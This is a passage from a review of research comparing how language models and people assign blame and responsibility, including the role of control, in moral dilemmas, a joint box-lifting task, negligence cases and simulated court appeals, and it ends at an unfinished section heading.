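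Claude v1 and GPT-3.5-turbo had similar agreement scores, but their estimated weights differed. Claude v1 seemed to favour acts that benefited the agent, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured acts that benefited only others. People usually find harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but none of the models showed a clear preference. Only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 disapproved of personal force, as people do.

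Some effects were weaker in models than in people, but at least one was stronger in davinci-003. In the stories about causation, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event the cause if it was abnormal, and the difference was larger for davinci-003.

Training on human feedback did not reliably bring models' judgements closer to people's. OpenAI made davinci-003 from davinci-002 by adding reinforcement learning. Agreement with people on causation rose from 37.8% to 41.3%, but agreement on the dilemmas fell from 32.3% to 20.2%. The fall is also uncertain because there were so few dilemmas.

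To test whether the models disagreed with people because they misread the stories, Nie and colleagues asked each model to explain its answers to ten dilemmas on which it had disagreed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo never misstated the facts, and Claude v1 did so twice. These three models' explanations tended to favour doing nothing, even when acting would have saved more people. This resembles the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues later measured, though ten explanations per model are weak evidence.

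### Changing avoidability and nothing else

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses eight versions of every scenario to separate overlapping features. There is one version for each combination of three features: whether the harm is avoidable, whether it is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent acts or fails to act. GPT-4 filled in the details of 50 scenarios, which gave 400 versions.

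In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would improve the facilities but temporarily close a place residents love. In the avoidable version, the park stays open if Noor does not go ahead. In the inevitable version, a city construction order would close it anyway.

A hundred people rated versions of ten scenarios, all with mild harms. They judged the agent's conduct less permissible when the harm was avoidable, by 0.24 on average. Whether the harm was a means or a side effect made a smaller difference, of 0.09. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 also gave lower ratings when the harm was avoidable. The avoidable and unavoidable versions of a scenario have the same agent, harm and benefit, so these results are better evidence than the comparison across published dilemmas that avoidability itself affects both people and models.

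People also thought that the agent intended the harm more when it was avoidable, by 0.33 on average, and the models' judgements again shifted in the same direction. Noor's plan is the same in both versions, so readers seem to infer something about her attitude from whether she could have spared the residents. Some of the effect on permissibility may therefore come from perceived intention.

Fränken and colleagues chose mild harms because severe ones can mask the effects of other features, so avoidability may matter less in stories about deaths. GPT-4 was also judging scenarios it had written itself.

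Work on later models has often examined features other than what the agent could control. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), for example, compared 19 models with people in over 100 languages. It examined the species, gender, fitness, status, age and number of those at risk.

### Five features of blame

The October 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues includes direct questions about blame and labels five features, including control. The definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words.

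| Feature | Present if the agent... | Does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | performed the act on purpose | wanting the harm |
| Voluntariness | acted without threats, orders or strong pressure | having a practical way to prevent the harm |
| Foreknowledge | knew that the harm could follow, or should have foreseen it | being able to stop it |
| Controllability | had the means, skill or opportunity to prevent the harm | knowing about the danger |
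| Obligation | had a duty to prevent the harm | having caused it directly |

Yu and colleagues label foreknowledge and controllability separately, whereas in Malle's path model both are parts of the capacity to prevent harm. Separate labels make it possible to identify someone who foresaw the danger but could not stop it.

The benchmark has two parts. For the first, the researchers wrote 472 scenarios from 11 templates, with events such as a car hitting a cyclist during a driving test, a diner having an allergic reaction and a surfer drowning. Some characters are connected only by the event, while others are a supervisor and a trainee, a parent and a child, or a superior and a subordinate who follows orders. The second part uses conflicts from Reddit. One language model rewrote the posts as short third-person stories, and another checked them.

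Every scenario exists in Chinese and English, with separate questions about responsibility and blame. The two experts answered all 8,800 questions without seeing the feature labels. Yu and colleagues dropped 1,161 questions because the experts disagreed. These probably include many of the cases where the relevance of control is most debatable.

The benchmark's design limits what it can show about control. In 320 of the 472 scenarios, only intention and foreknowledge vary, while the characters' roles fix their control, freedom and duties. If a template always gives one character the means to prevent the harm and another none, a difference in their ratings may come from their roles rather than their control. In the other 152 scenarios, control varies within a role. Every story also ends badly, so the benchmark cannot measure the outcome effect.

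The experts' answers also do not amount to the control principle. Their instructions give limited control as a reason to rate responsibility "medium" instead of "high", and as one reason to rate blame "low". An agent who deserves no blame can still be rated "no", but a model could match the experts while treating lack of control as only a partial excuse.

The mechanical rule that used the feature labels did worse on responsibility than on blame. It made control a key condition for responsibility and matched the experts on only 33.5% of responsibility questions, while always giving the most common answer matched them on 40.9%. This suggests that the experts did not treat control as a strict requirement, though part of the rule's poor score may be because it treated any missing label as if the feature were absent.

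### How the 2026 models scored

Yu and colleagues tested nine models through their developers' services and 23 that they ran themselves, ranging from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models were smaller or faster versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the same level as the experts, from "no" to "high", and how well its ranking of the characters in a story correlated with theirs. Scores are averages over four prompt styles.

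| Model | Responsibility, exact level | Blame, exact level | Responsibility, ranking | Blame, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Step-3.7-flash | 55.2% | 57.7% | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2% | 53.8% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 54.1% | 48.5% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.9% | 48% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 32 | 43.1% | 39.8% | 0.35 | 0.40 |

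GPT-5-mini scored highest on choosing the level of responsibility but 12 points below Grok-4.3 on blame. A model's score on one judgement is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other, which is another reason to ask about them separately. Among the 23 models the researchers ran themselves, larger ones usually did better on both tasks, though the larger models also differed in their training.

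Which model agreed more often with the experts depended on the relationship in the scenario. On blame between supervisors and trainees or parents and children, GPT-5-mini matched the experts 66.6% of the time and Grok-4.3 46.1%. In chains of command, GPT-5-mini matched them 44.7% of the time and Grok-4.3 62.0%. A study that used only the general and the platoon leader would have favoured Grok-4.3, and one that used only a student's laboratory accident might have favoured GPT-5-mini.

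GPT-5-mini's accuracy varied more with agents' foreknowledge than with their control. It matched the experts' level of blame for 60% of agents who knew or should have known what would happen, but only 36% of those who had no way of knowing. Grok-4.3 scored about the same for both (61% and 59%). As with control, the two groups of agents appear in different scenarios, so these gaps don't measure how much foreknowledge changes a model's verdict.

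That estimate would require the subtraction that Nie and colleagues used. A researcher would take scenarios that differ only in whether the agent has control, then subtract the average blame a model gives agents without control from the average it gives agents with control.

### Whether the reasoning supports the verdict

A model might write that a soldier could not have prevented an injury and then blame the soldier anyway. Yu and colleagues did not check whether the models' written reasoning matched their verdicts, but they did compare styles of prompt and examine what happens inside some of the models, which provides indirect evidence.

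When prompted to analyse all five features before answering, models averaged 41.9% accuracy, slightly better than with direct answers and slightly worse than with step-by-step reasoning without the list. Overlooking a feature is therefore probably not the usual reason models fail. On blame, the list raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 51.1% to 58.5% but lowered GPT-5-nano's from 49.8% to 44.1%. Asking models to review their first answer did not help on average.

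The internal tests used five open models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a story contained a given feature. They tested the probes for the written scenarios on types of event that were not in their training data. Probes for intention and obligation reached close to 90% accuracy in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for control varied more between models.

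The probes could detect much of this information before the models had written anything. Averaged over models, layers and features, they were right 73.8% of the time at the end of the prompt and 71.1% after the written reasoning, just before the verdict. So the reasoning did not generally make the features easier to detect, although it did for control in Qwen3-8B.

A probe can detect information that has no influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore pushed the hidden states towards the pattern for "feature present" or "feature absent" just before the verdict. They expected a push towards "present" to increase responsibility and blame, and a push towards "absent" to reduce them. A feature passed if the verdict moved as expected on significantly more than half of the questions, and if these pushes worked better than both a push in a random direction and one based on scrambled labels.

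Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for judgements of both responsibility and blame, in layers 60% and 80% of the way through. Foreknowledge affected both judgements in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Control passed least often of the five features, and only in isolated layers.

This is some reason to doubt that control strongly and consistently influences blame in these models. But the test was strict, because it counted a push as a failure unless the verdict changed by a full level. Information about control might also be spread across the hidden state in a way that a simple probe misses. The five models also did not include the benchmark's best performers, such as Grok-4.3.

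A researcher could test whether a model's verdict depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. If the model has written that a driver could not have stopped, the researcher could change this to say that the driver could have stopped, leave the story unchanged and let the model finish its answer. If the model assigned the same blame, the verdict probably did not depend on that sentence.

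## Joint tasks: what an agent did against what it could have done

Yu and colleagues labelled control as either present or absent, but people often have partial control over a result. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a judge can calculate how much each person could have changed the result. Two contestants on a fictional game show, BoxLifters, try to lift a box together. A language model then rates how much blame each deserves if they fail, or how much credit if they succeed.

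Each contestant has a strength *S* between 1 and 10, which is the greatest force they can exert. Their effort *E* is the fraction of that strength they use, from 0 to 1. Their force is the product of the two, *F* = *S* × *E*. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight, *W*. Contestants choose their effort but not their strength, so they only partly control their force.

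The prompt gives all these numbers and the result. After a failure, the model rates from 0 to 10 how much each contestant is "to be blamed for the team's loss". The researchers used 55 scenarios, and in each one the two contestants had the same strength, effort or force. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from earlier research and with seven formulas for assigning blame and credit.

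### Seven rules for assigning blame

Three of the formulas, or rules, each use only one of a contestant's actual force, strength or effort. The force rule comes from theories in which a cause directly produces its effect, as a push moves a cart. The strength rule reflects a finding that people blame stronger players more for failures, and the effort rule reflects evidence that people punish a lack of effort more than a lack of ability.

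Another three rules are counterfactual, meaning that they depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They use the probability *P* that a contestant would have changed the result by changing their own effort. After a failure, the calculation goes through every higher effort level *E*′ in steps of 0.01, up to 1, and keeps the partner's force fixed:

*P* = (1/*n*) Σ I[*E*′ × *S* + partner's *F* ≥ *W*]

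Here *n* is the number of higher effort levels, and I is 1 if the pair would have lifted the box and 0 if not. After a success, the calculation uses lower effort levels and counts those at which the pair would have failed.

Suppose Mia and Leo try to lift a box of weight 8. Mia has a strength of 3 and uses 90% of it, so her force is 2.7. Leo has a strength of 10 and uses 40% of it, so his force is 4. Their combined force is 6.7, so the lift fails. Even at full effort, Mia would have raised the total only to 7, so her *P* is 0. Leo had 60 higher effort levels, and 48 of them, from 53% up, would have been enough to lift the box, so his *P* is 0.8.

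| Rule | Blame after a failure | Mia | Leo | Mia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − *F* | 7.3 | 6.0 | 55% |
| Strength | *S* | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Effort | 1 − *E* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Own alternatives | *P* | 0 | 0.8 | 0% |
| Partner's alternatives | 1 − partner's *P* | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| Both contestants' alternatives | Average of the previous two | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Combined | Average of the effort rule and the rule for both contestants' alternatives | 0.1 | 0.75 | 12% |

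The rules use different scales, so only the comparison between Mia and Leo within a row is meaningful. The shares are illustrative because the language models rated each contestant separately and did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

For credit, the force rule uses *F* and the effort rule uses *E*. The formulas for strength and alternatives stay the same, but *P* now measures whether the lift would have failed with less effort. The combined rule averages the credit scores in the same way.

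### Why blaming low force penalises weakness

Only the force rule gives Mia more blame than Leo, though she nearly did her best and he held back. Under this rule her blame is 10 − (3 × *E*), which cannot fall below 7. Even at full effort, she would receive more blame than Leo receives at 40%. Leo could reduce his blame to 0 by trying his hardest, and he needs only 30% effort to match Mia's maximum force.

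This conflicts with the control principle, because nothing Mia could do during the lift would remove those 7 points. In real life she might have trained beforehand, but the scenario includes no such opportunity. The strength rule also bases blame on something contestants do not control, though it penalises the strong. Under the effort rule, anyone can avoid blame by trying their hardest.

The combined rule fits people's answers best, but it does not fully satisfy the control principle either. Suppose Leo's strength is 5 and he uses 80% of it. His force is still 4, but now he could not have saved the lift alone, because full effort would have brought the total only to 7.7. His *P* falls to 0. The box, Leo's force, and Mia's strength, effort and force are all unchanged, but her blame under the combined rule rises from 0.1 to 0.3 because Leo had less strength in reserve.

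In the three experiments of *Finding fault*, how much people blamed a team member depended on how close that person was to making a difference. If more teammates had succeeded, people tended to blame the member more when the team needed everyone's contribution, but less when one member's contribution could replace another's. A model that matched people perfectly on such tasks would still sometimes blame a person for how others performed.

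### What GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 did

Xiang and colleagues asked about each contestant in a separate prompt and presented the pair in both orders, which made four prompts per scenario. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each number from 0 to 10 and took the weighted average, rather than sampling many answers. For example, if a model gave 40% to "5" and 60% to "10", they recorded an 8.

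The clearest test is a failed lift in which both contestants made the same effort. People blamed them about equally, while all three models blamed the weaker one more. When the contestants exerted the same force, the models blamed them about equally, but people put more blame on the stronger one, who had tried less. When the contestants were equally strong, people, GPT-4o and GPT-4 all put more blame on whoever tried less, but GPT-4o-mini blamed both equally.

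After failures, the force rule correlated with the models' ratings at 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for GPT-4. People's ratings correlated with the combined rule at 0.92. Force was the best of the seven explanations, but a correlation of 0.71 means it accounted for only about half the variation in GPT-4's ratings.

The models matched people far better on credit than on blame:

| Model | Correlation with people, blame | Correlation with people, credit |
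|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

In a second experiment, the models decided how large a bonus to give each contestant. The contestants did not know about the bonus beforehand, so they could not have adjusted their effort to earn it. The force rule again fitted best, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.95. The human bonuses used for comparison came from *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2025), whose first two experiments had 360 participants. People's bonuses followed effort almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes.

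### Ten models from three companies

Later in 2025, *Actual or counterfactual?* by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the responsibility experiment to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and three of the rules. The number in a Llama or Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Blame: force | Blame: effort | Blame: combined | Credit: force | Credit: effort | Credit: combined |
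|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
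| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.78 | −0.70 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

For seven of the ten models, force explained blame better than effort or the combined rule. Qwen2.5-72B fitted all three about equally. On credit, force and the combined rule were within 0.05 of each other for every model except GPT-3.5, so the successful lifts provide little evidence about which rule a model resembles.

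Larger models generally agreed more with people about blame. But their ratings also tended to follow the force rule more closely, so the greater agreement does not mean they had started judging by effort.

The negative correlations for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B suggest a simpler mistake. Blame under the force rule rises as force falls, so a correlation of −0.78 means Qwen2.5-7B usually gave more blame to contestants who had exerted more force. It may have rated each contestant's contribution regardless of whether the prompt asked about credit or blame. If so, part of the improvement in larger models comes from reversing the scale for blame, which doesn't require considering what anyone could have done.

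### Why the difference appears after failures

Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be worse at judging whether more effort would have turned a failure into a success than at judging whether less effort would have turned a success into a failure. They connect this with evidence that models learn more efficiently from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones.

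The arithmetic of the task suggests another explanation. After a success, a contestant who had tried less would have exerted some force between 0 and their actual force. If neither contestant could have lifted the box alone, the probability that this would have lost the lift is approximately:

*P* = 1 − (surplus force ÷ own force)

The surplus is the pair's combined force minus the weight of the box. The formula does not include strength, and whoever exerted more force has the higher *P*. A judge who considers both contestants' alternatives will therefore agree with a judge who looks only at force about which contestant deserves more credit.

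After a failure, a contestant could have exerted any force between their actual force and their full strength, so the formula becomes:

*P* = 1 − (missing force ÷ own unused strength)

If a contestant's unused strength is less than the missing force, *P* is 0. Mia and Leo were 1.3 short. Mia had 0.3 of unused strength, so she could not have made up the difference, but Leo had 6 and could have. The force rule ignores unused strength, even though it determines who could have changed the result.

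A language model that judged contestants only by force would therefore match people's judgments fairly well after successes and poorly after failures, even if it were equally bad at both kinds of counterfactual reasoning. It would still differ somewhat from people after successes, because people also reward effort. When two successful contestants had exerted the same force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder.

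*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found a similar contrast when a model judged its own choices in an experiment on shared credit and blame. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, one of the ten models, were paired, and each chose how far to venture for food. Going further brought larger rewards and a higher risk of being caught by a predator. The midpoint of the two choices determined the pair's shared result. Agents and people both took more responsibility when they had chosen the riskier option. This relationship was about half as strong for the agents after a capture (a slope of 0.036 against 0.066) and slightly stronger for them after a successful harvest (0.049 against 0.042).

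The agent could control whether it made the riskier choice, unlike how strong it was, so a tendency to blame people for being weak cannot explain the weaker response after a capture. That response does fit the broader pattern that models differ most from people when something goes wrong. The researchers had given the agents fixed attitudes to risk, which may have made them more predictable than people.

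### A human bias, a new error or a question about causes

Unlike the models, people in this task did not blame the weaker of two contestants who tried equally hard, which suggests that the models did not simply copy a human bias. But preschool children do give more to collaborators who produce more, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that text on the internet may emphasise results over effort. A model could then have learned a general human interest in results and applied it where adults usually look at effort.

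They also suggest that the models reason poorly about counterfactuals or do not see why counterfactuals matter. This cannot fully explain the answers, because the prompt gives each contestant's effort as a percentage, and a model could follow the effort rule by reading that number without imagining any alternative. GPT-4 also responded to whether harm was avoidable in the moral dilemmas, but there the story described what would have happened otherwise, while in BoxLifters the judge has to work it out.

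The models may also have taken the question to be about causes. Rain can be "to blame" for a cancelled match without deserving moral criticism. Mia's weakness did help cause the failure, because with Leo's strength and her own effort she would have lifted the box alone. A judge who considered only causes could blame Mia for being weak and be right about the causes, but would have ignored whether she could control her weakness.

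The wording allows a causal reading, but two facts suggest that this does not fully explain the models' answers. People answered the same question about blame and still judged by effort. The models' answers also still depended on force when they were asked how large a bonus they wanted to give, which is not a question about causes. The bonuses do not establish a moral error, though, since employers often pay by output without implying that less productive workers are at fault.

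Hosseini and colleagues interpret their models' reluctance to call patients "at fault" as a more lenient way of separating causes from blame. If the GPT models had made the same distinction in BoxLifters, they could have recognised Mia's weakness as a cause without blaming her more than Leo.

If the ratings do express moral blame, blaming the weaker contestant more for the same effort is an error that people do not usually make in this task. The theories of moral luck that allow harm to increase blame do not justify it. When two contestants both use half their strength, the stronger one holds back more force, so a person who cares about lost contributions has more reason to blame that contestant.

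A better test would have both contestants try their hardest and fail. Neither could then have done more, so any blame would be for something they could not control, and a difference in blame between them would show how much a model penalises weakness. Researchers could ask separately how much each contestant caused the failure and how much moral criticism each deserves. They could also use reasoning models, which neither BoxLifters experiment included. The ten models tested answered with a single number and had no chance to calculate what each contestant could have done.

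### When a model suggests the alternatives

Language models can also change how people judge what someone could have done. In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments* (2025), Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger had people consider the actions open to an agent before deciding how much blame the agent deserved. People assigned more blame when a language model had listed the actions than when they had thought of the actions themselves.

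People usually think of a few default options, while models draw on large amounts of text and produce a broader, different set. Kirfel and colleagues attribute the increase in blame to differences in the kinds of options people and models list. Their conference abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

Whether the extra blame is justified depends on whether the agent could have taken the suggested actions. Suppose a chatbot points out that a driver whose brakes failed could have used the handbrake. If the handbrake worked and the driver had time to reach it, the suggestion corrects an oversight. If the car stopped within half a second, or the handbrake had failed too, the driver never had that option. Someone who blames the driver more because of the suggestion is then blaming them for something they could not control.

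## Simulated legal and medical decisions

In most of the experiments so far, a model only had to rate someone. Judges and doctors also have to decide what happens to the person, and their professions have rules for these decisions. Some of these rules deliberately depart from the control principle, so a model that applies them correctly may still treat people worse because of bad luck.

### How the law treats control

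Criminal law starts with a rule close to the control principle, generally punishing people only for a voluntary act, or for failing to do something they had a duty to do and could have done. The Model Penal Code does not count a reflex, a convulsion, a movement during sleep or an act under hypnosis as voluntary, so Frankfurt's Jones would be acquitted under it if Black had hypnotised him. In 1944, an Alabama court overturned a man's conviction for being drunk on a public highway because police officers had arrested him at home and taken him there. But people can still be punished for earlier choices that led to an involuntary act. In 1956, New York's highest court let prosecutors try a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and drove anyway.

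The law is less consistent about threats. The Model Penal Code excuses someone who commits a crime under a threat of violence that a reasonably firm person could not have resisted. Under the traditional common-law rule, however, duress is no defence to murder, even if the defendant killed an innocent person to save his own life.

Negligence law can hold people to a standard they are unable to meet. In 1837, an English court heard the case of a man who had ignored warnings about his haystack, which then caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking better judgement. The court still held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence.

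Under strict liability, perfect care is no defence. A company that blasts rock with explosives must generally pay for the damage it causes however careful it was, and in some places a shopkeeper who sells contaminated food commits an offence despite taking every reasonable precaution. Legal consequences also depend on results. The law punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, and a negligent driver owes no damages if they hit nobody but usually has to pay for the whole injury if they hit someone with an unusually fragile skull.

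These rules are also meant to compensate victims and discourage dangerous work, so a model that holds the careful blasting company liable is not necessarily blaming it. None of the experiments below involves duress, an involuntary act or strict liability, so they don't show how models handle the doctrines most directly related to control.

### Custom, cost and the reasonable person

People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would. The best-known way to work out how much care that is comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Under the Hand formula, someone must take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

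*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a brake check costs $50, and skipping it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200,000 of harm. The expected loss is $200, which is more than the check costs, so skipping it is negligent. If the check cost $500, skipping it would not be negligent. The formula uses only the risk beforehand, so if two drivers skip the same check, it treats them as equally negligent even if one hits a child and the other hits nobody.

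Another approach is to ask what most people do. Hand rejected custom as the final test in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Ordinary people seem to care more about custom. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had 99 people judge four accidents in which someone had failed to take a precaution. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and whether it was cheap or expensive. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a score on a 21-point scale.

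Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment on seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium. Each session covered only one accident, so a model could not adjust its answer to fit an earlier one. In half the sessions, the model played a specific person, such as a 61-year-old woman with a high-school education. The table shows how many points the negligence score rose when the precaution was common instead of rare, and when it was cheap instead of expensive.

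| Judges | Effect of custom | Effect of low cost | Custom ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| Models playing a person | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models with no persona | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

Custom mattered more than cost in every row, and among the individual models playing a person, only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight. Arbel concludes that models have learned how ordinary people judge negligence and do not just repeat legal doctrine. But the ratios in the last column suggest that models draw on both. When used without a persona, as most people use chatbots, models gave cost nearly as much weight as custom.

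The effect of cost on people was small enough to be due to chance. Arbel suggests two possible explanations. Models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or people may care about cost but Jaeger's study was too small to show it. The second could explain only part of the gap, because the human effect was unlikely to be above 2.56 points (the upper end of its 95% confidence interval), and the models' effects were much larger.

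Everyone in these scenarios could have taken the precaution, so the experiment does not measure blame without control. It is indirectly relevant because people do not control what others do. Two people who skip the same precaution, at the same cost and risk, should get the same blame unless we can infer something else about them from custom. We might be able to, since someone who skips a common precaution is more likely to have known about it. Repeating the experiment with each person's knowledge stated would show whether models penalise people merely for being unusual.

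Arbel's replication of a study on consent suggests that models don't always exaggerate human patterns of judgment. In the study, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer but undermined the customer's consent less. Seven of eight models showed the same pattern. On 7-point scales, the gap between the two lies was larger for models than for people in how much the lie mattered (1.40 against 0.85), but much smaller in consent (0.35 against 1.04).

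### A war-crimes appeal

Models in the role of a judge have followed the law more closely than real judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 students. A trial court had convicted a military leader of helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question on appeal was whether he was guilty only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

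The researchers varied whether the precedent, an earlier decision by the same tribunal, supported upholding or reversing the conviction. They also varied the description of the defendant, who had either expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation after the war, or ridiculed the tribunal and shown no remorse. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

GPT-4o upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points more often when the precedent supported doing so, and the defendant's attitude made no significant difference. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction about 35 points more often than the sympathetic defendant's, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. The contrast was greatest when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. In those cases, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91% of the time for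 the students and 40% for the judges.

This experiment tests whether a legally irrelevant fact influences the verdict, not whether control does. The defendant had the same power to give or withhold help in every version, and remorse after a war cannot change what he could have prevented during it. It is slightly uncertain whether the remorse is legally irrelevant, because a judge could take it as evidence that the defendant had never intended the crimes.

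Posner and Saran could not easily make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's later conduct but dismissed it. Asking it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider the wider consequences of a ruling, changed its explanation but not its verdict. The defendant's attitude made a significant difference only when GPT-4o took the role of a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision.

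They also tried the appeal on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, with two temperature settings each. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight combinations of model and temperature that could process the full case file. In one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite of the expected effect, with more convictions for the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising the trial judgment and the precedent for GPT-4o removed the subtle details that made the defendant sympathetic. But by their own account, those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the difference between the models needs another explanation.

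Whether following precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the human judges depends on what judges are supposed to do. Posner and Saran doubt that it did, because its decisions resembled those of students, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Their argument assumes that experience improved the judges' decisions in this case. It may have, but the experiment can't test this because it has no independent measure of a good decision.

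### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

In a second replication, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, which 61 US federal judges had decided in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and the court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps damages for such losses at $250,000, but Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

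In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. They also varied where the crash took place and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic.

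GPT-5 gave the answer the researchers considered legally correct in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic person. But the judges seemed reluctant to cap the damages. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46% of the versions they received. Posner and Saran think the judges may have wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation.

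| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

None of the eight models responded to sympathy, though Llama 4 Scout had done so in the war-crimes appeal. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, following the law every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived.

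The judges may have made fewer mistakes than the comparison suggests. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh several connections, so a judge who chose the law of the crash site was not necessarily wrong.

This case doesn't test whether a model blames people for what they could not control, because fault is never at issue. It does show how following the law can make damages depend on luck. Under Wyoming's rule, the same careless driving could lead to damages of $250,000 or $750,000, depending on which side of a state border the crash happened. GPT-5 applied that rule without exception. A judge who ignored it might have come closer to treating equal carelessness equally, though the judges who avoided the cap were probably thinking of the victim.

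### The order of the evidence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models also ignore the order in which a judge reads the evidence, which should never matter. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the conditions, they also gave a rating after the first passage. The human baseline came from 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

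The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating passage came last.

| | One rating | Two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The models and people all gave more weight to what they had read last. This effect was about as large in GPT-4o as in people, and much smaller in GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's final rating was also higher, in both orders, when it had to give an early rating, which was not true of people. Telling the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully or to be ready to justify their answers did not reliably remove these effects. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the effect of order by only 0.32 points.

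The question was how likely the defendant was to have committed the crime, so the experiment tests neither control nor blame. But order could also affect studies of blame, where a vignette might describe the failed brakes before or after the injured child. If models weigh the last detail most, changing the order alone could change how much they blame the driver. Researchers should therefore vary the order, particularly with older models.

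### Patients whose habits made them ill

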